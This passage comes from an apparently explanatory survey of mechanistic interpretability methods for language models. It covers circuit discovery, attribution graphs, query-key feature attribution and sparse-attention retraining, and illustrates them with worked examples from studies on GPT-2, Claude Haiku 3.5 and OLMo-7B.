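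The answer also depends on what researchers replace an activation with. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output. They instead used average activations over sentences with three different names. Averages over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which the ablation is meant to remove.

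*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, on the indirect-object task, different combinations of ablation method and metric detect different incomplete sets of heads, and that none recovers the whole known circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, scores circuits in six ways because a single faithfulness measure can reverse the ranking of methods. A faithful circuit may also be only one of several adequate descriptions of how a model performs a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for cases in which two circuits with little overlap are both faithful.

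### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues' method required a lot of human judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided such work into three steps: choosing a task and a metric, choosing the units to study, and patching repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. They automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC.

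ACDC starts at the output and moves backwards. It replaces the value on one edge with the value from a corrupted input and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a set threshold, the algorithm deletes the edge and tries the next. On sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should exceed 17, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

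ACDC was less reliable on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms. It did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs, although it recovered one of the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. It is also slow because it runs the model separately for every edge it tests.

Edge attribution patching, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced, estimates all the effects at once:

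estimated effect = gradient × (original value − corrupted value)

The gradient is the rate at which the performance measure changes with the value on that edge. If an edge carries 3 on the original input and 1 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect of patching is 1. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest estimates. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas ACDC would need tens of thousands of runs on GPT-2 small.

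This method is faster but less accurate. The formula assumes the effect grows linearly, and it treats each edge separately, so it can miss backups and other interactions. A widely used refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and original inputs, which reduces errors from curvature but not from interactions.

Researchers can now search larger models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAP-IG to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than the leading models, and keeps the smallest circuit it finds that is at least 85% faithful. Much of the interpretive work still isn't automated. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that these methods return a set of connected parts without showing what the parts do. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments,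 like the copying test, to learn that.

### From one circuit per task to one per prompt

All these circuits describe average behavior over many similar sentences, which can hide failures on individual sentences. Explaining why a model gave a certain answer requires a circuit for that prompt.

Wu and Barez (2025) found in *Query Circuits* that existing methods work poorly on single prompts. With a budget of 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, a circuit for the whole task recovered about 65% of GPT-2 small's performance, while circuits for individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average. Gradients are noisy, and averaging over many prompts removes some of the noise.

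One method is to generate nine paraphrases of a prompt, build a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keep the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original. In a test on multiple-choice exam questions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, reached an average score of 0.6. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model exactly, and 0 means that its error is at least as large as the change in the model's own result when the question is corrupted. Without the paraphrases, a circuit needed about 200,000 edges to do as well.

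A circuit picked as the best of ten may reproduce the answer by luck. Wu and Barez checked one indirect-object prompt, using circuits of 500 edges each. They found 66 edges that appeared in the circuit for the whole task and in every circuit from the prompt and its paraphrases, which they read as preliminary evidence of a common mechanism. The other 434 edges in each circuit are missing from at least one of the others.

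*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that explains why a head attended where it did, using activations from a single forward pass and no corrupted inputs. ACC++ splits the head's query-key computation into separate directions and calculates how much each earlier part of the model contributed along each one. It then removes the most influential contributions, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there, and ACC++ traces each one back in the same way. For indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits average 154 edges, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method.

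Franco and colleagues compared circuits across prompts and found that those in GPT-2 small fell into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject came first. If the subject comes first ("John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to"), several heads mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair, and one of the name movers uses that signal. If "Mary" comes first, the same name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both orders, so their single circuit combines two somewhat different mechanisms. In another small model, Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into groups by sentence wording instead.

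*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) also uses a single forward pass but a different calculation. Its method recovers three of the connections between head classes that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small. In models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, it finds the expected pattern, in which the second mention of the subject loses credit for the prediction and the first keeps it. Two independent methods recover much of the original circuit, which is good evidence that the circuit was not just a product of path patching.

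These circuits can be found quickly, but they can still be hard to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. When an MLP sends the signal that directs a head's attention, ACC++ also identifies only the MLP, not what caused it to send the signal.

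## Explaining attention through learned features

Attention heads are coarse units for describing a circuit. A single head can perform several unrelated functions, as the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does, so finding a head in a circuit doesn't show which function it performs there. Researchers can get a finer description by learning features from a trained model's activations and tracing how those features influence one another.

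### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations at one place in a finished model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. Its encoder converts each activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, almost all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction per feature and rebuilds the vector by scaling each direction by its feature's activation and adding the results. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the amount of feature activity. A vector of several thousand numbers might break down into 3 times a "plural noun" direction plus 2 times a "furniture" direction, plus a remainder the decoder could not rebuild. People or language models label each feature after training by reading texts on which it is active.

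This describes what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder helps explain the part of that computation done by the MLPs. It also has an encoder and a decoder, but researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Models often amplify the same information across several layers, and one cross-layer feature can replace all of those steps. This makes the result easier to read, but the replacement works somewhat differently from the original MLPs.

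### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

With a transcoder in place of the MLPs, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the active transcoder features.
2. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, add the difference back as an "error node". The patched model now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
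3. Calculate the edges between nodes. An edge is the activation of the source feature multiplied by its weight to the target, so a feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, at a loss of about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The researchers then group similar features by hand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completed with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin", and a shortcut that bypasses Texas. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested the path in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated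 California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The edges in step 3 are simple multiplications only because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights at the values recorded in step 1. With the weights fixed, a head multiplies vectors by constants, and the effects of different features add together. If the weights could change, the effect of one feature on another would depend, through the softmax, on everything else in the text.

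The drawback is that the graph shows what a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the predicted "Sally", which explains less than the older work on induction heads did. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". Their follow-up tests also held attention fixed, so those tests could not supply the missing explanation. Researchers still build graphs this way, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), and the method works well enough when the interesting step happens in the MLPs.

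### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, repaired the omission in July 2025. Their starting point is that an attention score, before the softmax, is bilinear: doubling the vector at either the query position or the key position doubles the score. If x is the residual stream at the query position, y the residual stream at the key position, and W the product of the head's query and key matrices (with the division by √d included), then

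score = xᵀWy

Sparse autoencoders supply a breakdown of each vector:

x = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + bias + error

y = Σⱼ cⱼvⱼ + bias + error

Here the u's and v's are feature directions, and the a's and c's are their activations. Multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

Each term in the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature, so researchers can rank the pairs by the size of their terms and read the features' labels.

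Suppose a head attends from "belong" to "keys" in "The keys on the hall table belong to Anna". Two features are active at each position, with these made-up activations and pair weights:

| Query feature at "belong" | Key feature "subject noun" (activation 1.5) | Key feature "plural noun" (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Verb that needs a subject" (activation 2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
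| "Plural verb" (activation 1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The feature pairs add up to 3.7. If the bias and error terms contribute another 0.3, the score is 4. Three quarters of that comes from pairing the feature for a verb that needs a subject with the feature for a subject noun, and the plural match adds a little.

This is informative only for heads that matter to the prediction, so Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. This contribution, which they call the head loading, is the product of the source activation, the target activation, the attention weight, and a measure of how strongly the head's value and output matrices turn the source feature's direction into the target's.

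Head loadings are hard to compute between distant layers because the number of routes multiplies with each layer. In GPT-2 small, information can pass through any of a layer's 12 heads or skip them all, so there are 13⁵ (about 370,000) routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. To do this they gave up transcoders, so the edges that run through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

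### Aunt Sally and the yellow banana

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the text combine a tendency to attend to names in general with a tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the candidate heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads compensate, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

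Kamath and colleagues found a less expected mechanism when they prompted Claude Haiku 3.5 to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model outputs "Yes", and it outputs "No" if the colour is red. In both cases, fairly similar "banana" features feed the features that lead to the answer, but through different heads. Yellow and banana together raise the attention scores of what the researchers call concordance heads and lower those of discordance heads, while red and banana do the reverse. A graph with frozen attention would have missed this, because the computation consists of choosing between the two sets of heads. The researchers found no clear evidence for the more obvious mechanism, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

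In a test of this account, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer flipped to "No". The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently by detecting that a number belongs to a sequence with steps of 5, without first computing the sum. It is unknown how many other kinds of statement they check.

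One of several limits Kamath and colleagues list is that the method explains scores, while the attention weights also depend on competition between tokens. In the made-up example above, a higher score for "table" would lower the weight on "keys" without changing the breakdown of the score for "keys". A researcher has to check the other tokens by hand to find such effects.

The Aunt Sally analysis also ignores position, which must matter when a text mentions several aunts. In a multiple-choice example, the researchers could see that heads attend to "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid much of how the model worked out which answer was correct. The number of terms is also a problem, because with a hundred active features at each position, a single score in a single head has 10,000 feature pairs.

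### Features spread across several heads

Query-key attribution examines one head at a time, so it could mislead if a behaviour is spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. Jermyn and colleagues looked for this with a multitoken transcoder, which stands in for an attention layer. It has an encoder at the tokens that information comes from and a decoder at the tokens it goes to. Each feature also has a head loading vector, which sets how much each real head's attention pattern contributes to the feature's own. If the vector is 0.6 for one head and 0.4 for another, and those heads give a token weights of 0.5 and 1, the feature attends to that token with a weight of 0.7. Unlike Kamath and colleagues' head loadings, the vector stays the same from prompt to prompt.

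In an 18-layer model, features for induction had very similar recipes that relied mainly on known induction heads. The version that tied each feature to one head fitted less well, and its features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. Features may also be spread across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error.

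This evidence is indirect, since it shows only that a stand-in fits better when it can mix heads. Luger and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier study, wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example, in a real language model, of a behaviour that looks obscure in each head alone but becomes clear across several heads together. They also point out that a head can do several jobs without superposition, because it can write each job's output in a separate direction. An MLP neuron has only one output direction and needs other neurons to make its meaning clear.

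*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from October, splits the model's weights, rather than its activations, into components. The components in attention layers usually span several heads, including those involved in attending to the previous token. This is good evidence that heads share work. It may not be the example Luger and colleagues want, since several heads could share the task of attending to the previous token and each still be easy to interpret.

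### What "position" means in the indirect-object task

Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers. Wang and colleagues had shown that GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit marks the repeated name mostly by its position, but not what "position" meant. It could have been the name's place in the sentence or its distance from the earlier mention. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to answer this question.

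Hundreds of autoencoder features were active at the second "John", but removing them one at a time showed that three in layer 5 mattered much more than the rest. Two of them respond to a repeated name that first appeared before "and", as in "John and Mary", and one responds to a repeated name that first appeared after it. All three come mainly from the same induction head, whose attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both cases.

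The researchers then tested this without using the autoencoders. They took the outputs of the two layers with induction heads at the second "John" and replaced them with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text, but the same order around "and". This changed both the absolute position of the names and the distance between them, yet 93% of the logit difference remained, where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", about 43% remained. The signal therefore depends heavily on "and", though probably not entirely.

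This fits well with a later result from Franco and colleagues, who used a different method to find the signal for the second item in a pair. Neither result was visible at the level of whole heads.

The autoencoders were less useful elsewhere in the circuit. Replacing the real outputs with the autoencoders' reconstructions barely affected performance in layers 1 to 6 but clearly reduced it in layers 0, 7 and 8. The researchers therefore could not use the autoencoders to study much of the circuit, including the S-inhibition heads. Jermyn and colleagues also added such features to attribution graphs and found them moderately useful, but less so than they had expected. Features of a layer's output describe what the heads produced, so they cannot explain how an attention pattern formed.

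### Contrastive covariances

Learning features for the query-key computation itself has been difficult. Jermyn and colleagues trained matched pairs of query and key features to reproduce a head's attention pattern, but could not get a close match with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they did get, however many features they added.

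Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this training by choosing the feature in advance. Suppose a prompt lists several items and then asks for the fruit. The method works as follows:

1. Multiply every entry of the final token's query by every entry of a fruit's key, which gives a square matrix. Average these matrices over many prompts to get C⁺.
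2. Do the same with the keys of items that are not fruit, to get C⁻.
3. Subtract to get ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. Anything that affects fruit and other items equally cancels out.
4. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, to split ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared size is the feature's dimension.

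Lee and colleagues first checked the method on small artificial heads whose features they had designed. It found the right dimensions when the head had enough dimensions for all the features, but not when the features had to share them.

In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that categories such as fruit, animals and vehicles each take up a single dimension in heads that pick out items of a requested category. Swapping this part of the key between a fruit and an animal, for example, moved much of the attention from one to the other, far more than swapping random dimensions did.

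In a second task, the model had to identify which box held the jam from sentences such as "the jam is in box Z". Some heads matched the jam to its box both by its place in the list, encoded in two or three dimensions, and by the word itself, encoded in nine or ten. Swapping both encodings moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping either one alone moved only some of it.

In both tasks, some attention did not move and part of the scores remained unexplained, so these heads also use other information. The method takes little compute, but it can find only what researchers have thought to look for. The dimensions it finds also depend on how the researcher defines a match, which may differ from how the model divides things up.

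### HeadVis

HeadVis, a tool from Luger and colleagues, helps researchers find out what a head does when they have no hypothesis yet. It displays a head's attention over a large body of text and runs query-key attribution on any pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues studied the line-width head and three others in Claude Haiku 3.5, and those three differ greatly in how well they can be explained.

The easiest head to explain is an induction head that works on sounds. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The pair of features that contributes most to the attention score is one for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would copy a word.

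Another head attends to the correct answer in Kamath and colleagues' multiple-choice example. In ordinary text, the same head also helps the model classify the sentiment of a passage or write the next speaker's name in a dialogue, with entirely different features each time. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that its one general function is to retrieve content the model has marked as relevant, but they could not state this precisely enough to test it. A head like this is a problem for explaining attention through feature pairs, because its behaviour may be a single unit that no short list of pairs can describe.

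The remaining head attends to items that do not belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one city from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities. The rule was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for example, "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") attended to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87.

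Attribution explained this case by showing that an earlier head had attended to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08. A heatmap would have shown only a seemingly meaningless link between "Ivory" and "a".

### Costs and what remains unexplained

Most of these methods need a trained dictionary of features before anyone can use them to explain a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. They estimate that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours, or about 160 days, on the same chip. Their own transcoders were larger, with up to 10 million features for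 their 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude Haiku 3.5.

The largest dictionaries still left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku, and these errors build up from layer to layer. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model without correction, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only half the test prompts. Those prompts excluded the easiest predictions, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

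Error nodes hide this gap in an attribution graph because they make the output match the original model's. The replacement score measures how much they hide by giving the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence passed through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. With ordinary per-layer transcoders, the score was 0.37.

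Newer designs have brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers and scores 0.04 higher than a version with a fixed number per layer. Its evaluation covers 100 prompts, which is substantial given how resource-intensive graphs are.

A good score does not guarantee that the replacement works like the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which this score measures, from replacement, which requires the substitute to predict the same tokens as the model when run on its own and to respond to changes in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this second requirement by changing a feature in both the 18-layer model and its corrected replacement. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but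 they diverged considerably over the following layers. This is a good reason to trust short paths in a graph more than long ones, and to test both in the real model.

People then have to read the graph, which Anthropic estimated in 2025 takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They made that estimate before Kamath and colleagues added attention to the graphs, and neither team has published a comparable figure since.

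Adding attention makes the graphs more informative but larger, because they must now show which heads carry each edge and which tokens those heads attend to. How much larger depends partly on the model's own attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that explaining 90% of an edge in GPT-2 took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads after the model was retrained to attend sparsely.

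## Retraining a finished model so that it attends to fewer tokens

The 16-fold reduction comes from a method that lies between explanation after training and built-in constraint. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) further trained finished language models to close as many attention links as possible while keeping the prediction loss near its original level. Each link lets one token take information from another through one head. They then explained the retrained models with the usual tools, such as activation patching and attribution graphs. Their work has also appeared under the title *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.

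*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) had already developed the method for world models, which predict how a scene will change. In *SPARTAN*, each token represents an object, such as the ball in a game of Pong, and a link represents one object's influence on another.

### A gate on every link

Softmax gives every earlier token some weight, and penalising the weights does not change that. The weights at each position always add up to 1, so a penalty on their total has no effect. A penalty that favours uneven weights can push most of them close to zero, but thousands of tiny weights can still carry information. Ignoring weights below some threshold is not safe either because, as Lei and colleagues point out, a model can use any token whose weight is above zero, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that the tokens it needs get the largest weights.

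Some replacements for softmax do produce exact zeros. Meister and colleagues used sparsegen, a generalisation of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity. *AdaSplash-2*, by Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, speeds up another, α-entmax. But the weights still add up to 1, so every head has to take information from at least one token at every position, even when doing so adds nothing useful.

Draye and colleagues keep the softmax and add a gate to every link. For each pair of tokens in each head, the model draws a random 0 or 1. The probability of drawing 1, which opens the gate, is

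σ(q·k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−q·k))

where q and k are the same query and key that produce the attention score. The head computes its attention weights as before, multiplies each weight by its gate, and only then adds up the values. A gate of 0 blocks the link completely.

The earlier example "Anna lost her" shows how retraining can close a gate without changing the attention weights. The scaled scores at "her" were 2, 1 and 0. If the queries and keys have 64 entries, the products before scaling are eight times as large:

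| At the position of "her" | "Anna" | "lost" | "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original product q·k | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Chance that the gate is open | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Product after subtracting 12 | 4 | −4 | −12 |
| Chance that the gate is open | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| Attention weight in both cases | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 12 from all three products does not change the weights. But the gates depend on the products themselves. Retraining can therefore close most of a head's links by lowering all its products together, while keeping the product for the token that matters above zero.

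Because the gate acts after the softmax, closed links still count in the softmax's total. If only the gate for "Anna" is open, the head moves 0.67 times the value of "Anna". A mask that left only "Anna" would act before the softmax and raise the weight to 1. If every gate is closed, the head moves nothing, which ordinary attention cannot do.

This may be why the retrained GPT-2 makes so little use of attention sinks. In the original model, the share of attention that goes to the opening marker rises after the early layers and stays high. In the retrained model, it falls sharply after the first three layers and is about zero from the sixth layer on. We would expect this if sinks exist to absorb surplus weight, since a closed gate does the same job. But the retraining also penalises links to the sink like any others, which could also explain the drop.

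Random choices between 0 and 1 make it difficult to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, which training requires. Draye and colleagues use a standard workaround, the Gumbel-softmax trick. The model uses the exact 0 or 1 to compute its output, and the training algorithm uses a smooth approximation to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

### A penalty that sets its own strength

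The retraining penalises the expected number of open links, which is the sum of σ(q·k) over all pairs of tokens in every head and layer. In the example, this sum is 2.5 with the original products and 1.0 after subtracting 12. Each open link adds the same penalty, whatever its attention weight and however far apart the two tokens are.

The strength of such a penalty is hard to choose in advance. Lei and colleagues found that their model was sensitive to it, and too strong a penalty left the model with no links at all. Both teams therefore choose a target loss, τ, and look for the model with the fewest links that still meets it:

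minimise (expected links) subject to loss ≤ τ

To train on this, they combine the two parts into one objective with a multiplier, λ:

expected links + λ × (loss − τ)

Training alternates between updating the model's parameters to reduce this objective and updating λ to increase it. When the loss is above the target, λ rises, so accuracy gets more weight and the model can reopen links. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and the link count dominates.

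Lei and colleagues multiply λ at each update by exp(loss − τ) and a step-size constant. With that constant at 1, a loss 0.05 above the target τ raises λ by about 5% per update, so 50 such updates in a row would make it 12 times as large. They start λ high, so the model learns to predict well before it loses links.

Draye and colleagues describe the same balance in their larger run, on OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The pressure to close links rose slowly while the loss stayed at its target. About 100,000 steps into the 400,000-step run, the loss spiked, and the pressure eased automatically until the model recovered. They also added a term that penalises differences between the retrained model's predictions and the original's. This keeps the outputs similar but does not require the model to compute them the same way.

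SPARTAN penalises paths between words, while Draye and colleagues penalise links layer by layer, and this difference matters for interpretation. If "table" attends to "keys" in one layer and "belong" attends to "table" in the next, there are two links but three paths between different words, because information from "keys" can also reach "belong" through "table". Under Draye and colleagues' method, this indirect path adds no penalty beyond that for its two links.

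### How many links remain

Draye and colleagues retrained all the parameters of GPT-2's smallest version. For OLMo-7B they used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the full ones. The perplexities and the links per token below follow from their figures:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.24 |
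| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Final loss | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Perplexity, before and after | 32.5 and 33.1 | 9.4 and 9.8 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Open links per token in each head | 0.07 to 0.14 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Perplexity rises by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. Draye and colleagues say the method makes attention sparse "without sacrificing performance", which slightly overstates the result for OLMo, although its benchmark scores stayed close to the original model's. They chose how large an increase to allow, since a tighter limit makes training slower.

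Sparsity could reduce performance by more than these gaps. GPT-2 went through 1.2 million further training steps on OpenWebText, a public imitation of its original training data. An ordinary GPT-2 would probably have improved with the same extra training, so the fair comparison is with that improved model rather than the one OpenAI released. The problem is smaller for OLMo, which Draye and colleagues retrained on its original training dataset.

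The number of links per token is given as a range because Draye and colleagues do not specify whether their percentages are of all pairs of positions or only the pairs the mask allows. A head that processes 64 tokens has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, of which 2,080 remain after the mask blocks attention to later tokens. If 0.22% of those 2,080 are open, each head has about 4.6 open links for the whole sequence, or 0.07 per token. Using 4,096 roughly doubles both figures. Either way, a typical head in the retrained GPT-2 moves no information at most positions. The model's 144 heads together have about 10 to 20 open links per token, compared with nearly 4,700 before retraining.

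OLMo's percentage is only twice GPT-2's, but each token has about 16 times as many open links in each head, mainly because the sequences are eight times as long. With 1,024 heads, that comes to between 1,200 and 2,300 links per token. This is far fewer than the original 260,000 or so, but still too many for anyone to read as an explanation of one prediction. On longer texts, a percentage makes attention look sparser than it is for someone trying to read the links.

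### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues introduce the idea with a toy model that adds two-digit numbers. To add 47 and 38, the sparse version attends from each digit of the answer to the two digits above it (7 and 8, then 4 and 3), and in the next layer it attends to the carried 1. An ordinary version also gets the sums right, but it spreads information about every digit over all the positions, and its attention maps show no recognisable method. The penalty can therefore lead to an algorithm that people recognise. But they trained the toy model from scratch with the penalty, so it does not show that retraining produces equally clean results in a model that has already learned another method.

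To measure the size of circuits in the retrained language models, they ranked heads or links by how much patching each one changed the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They then kept the highest-ranked parts, froze the others, and recorded how many parts they had to keep to preserve 90% of that preference.

On a task that requires copying a repeated sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads and the retrained version needed 9. Those 9 attend back by a fixed distance, as induction heads do on a repeated sequence. On the other tasks, such as the indirect-object task and choosing a later year, the retrained model's circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the original's.

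Some of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit cannot have more open links than the model does. GPT-2 kept about one link in 450 and OLMo about one in 230, so even the largest reduction in a circuit is smaller than the reduction in the whole model, and each task now uses a larger share of the remaining links. The drop in the number of heads is more informative, because the penalty does not directly limit how many heads a task can use.

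A circuit can meet the 90% criterion and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that their own circuit for GPT-2 small scored well on faithfulness but failed the harder tests of completeness. Retraining might help by removing backup routes, because the penalty raises the loss for every link they use. Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, as Wang and colleagues did, and comparing the results would test whether the backup routes are gone.

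### "The opposite of large"

Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to complete, because adding attention to a graph means examining the pairs of key and query positions behind each edge. After retraining, Draye and colleagues had 16 times fewer pairs to examine, and the analysis took minutes instead of hours.

Their main example is the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "`, which the model should complete with "small". They trained a cross-layer transcoder on the retrained GPT-2 and built a graph with 459 features, then removed the minor ones, leaving 82. Most of these fall into four groups: features for opposition, for size, for text inside quotation marks or brackets, and for promoting "small" or related words. The replacement score is 0.82, so 18% of the influence still passes through error nodes.

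The most important edge runs from "large" to the final position. Only a few heads contribute much to it, and they attend from the final position almost exclusively to "large". Draye and colleagues examined the features behind that attention in one late-layer head. On the key side, features for size and opposition at "large" attract the attention. On the query side, most of the leading features at the final position concern quotation marks. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model first marks "large" as the word whose opposite is required, and that these heads then retrieve it and convert its representation into that of "small".

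This is a more complete account than a graph with frozen attention could give, and the same analysis of the original GPT-2 produced a much more complicated circuit. The feature labels are the weak point. One feature in the "opposite" group responds to passages containing the word "wider", as in "the wider region", and one in the "large" group responds to "full of". Both could relate to a question about size, but the evidence doesn't fully support calling the first one "opposite". The account also relies on attributions, so a stronger test would be to change the "opposition" features and check whether the heads still attend to "large", similar to the test Kamath and colleagues ran on the yellow banana.

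### Whether the right links survive

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which tokens ought to influence which, so there is no list of correct links to compare with the links that remain after retraining. World models are better for this comparison because the correct links can be known. In simulated Pong, for example, the paddles follow the ball at every moment, but the ball depends on a paddle only when they collide.

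Lei and colleagues scored SPARTAN by counting how many links one would have to add or remove to match the true ones. The average was 1.5 in Pong, compared with 6.4 for an ordinary transformer whose attention weights they cut off at a threshold. In a simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the averages were 1.2 and 6.3. The ordinary transformer did worse even though they chose its threshold to give it the best possible score, which requires knowing the true links. SPARTAN's predictions were also slightly more accurate in both simulations.

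This is the best evidence that penalising links preserves the meaningful ones, but the conditions favour the method. The scenes contain only a handful of objects, each already separated into its own token, and the model trains with the penalty from the beginning. In a language model, by contrast, a token soon contains information from other tokens, so a link to it can mean many things.

The penalty does not depend on distance, so the surviving links can be long. It produces edge sparsity without positional locality. Lei and colleagues' test on recorded traffic shows why a limit on distance would be a poor substitute. A car far ahead travelling in the same direction can affect how a driver behaves, while a much closer car in the opposite lane often doesn't matter.

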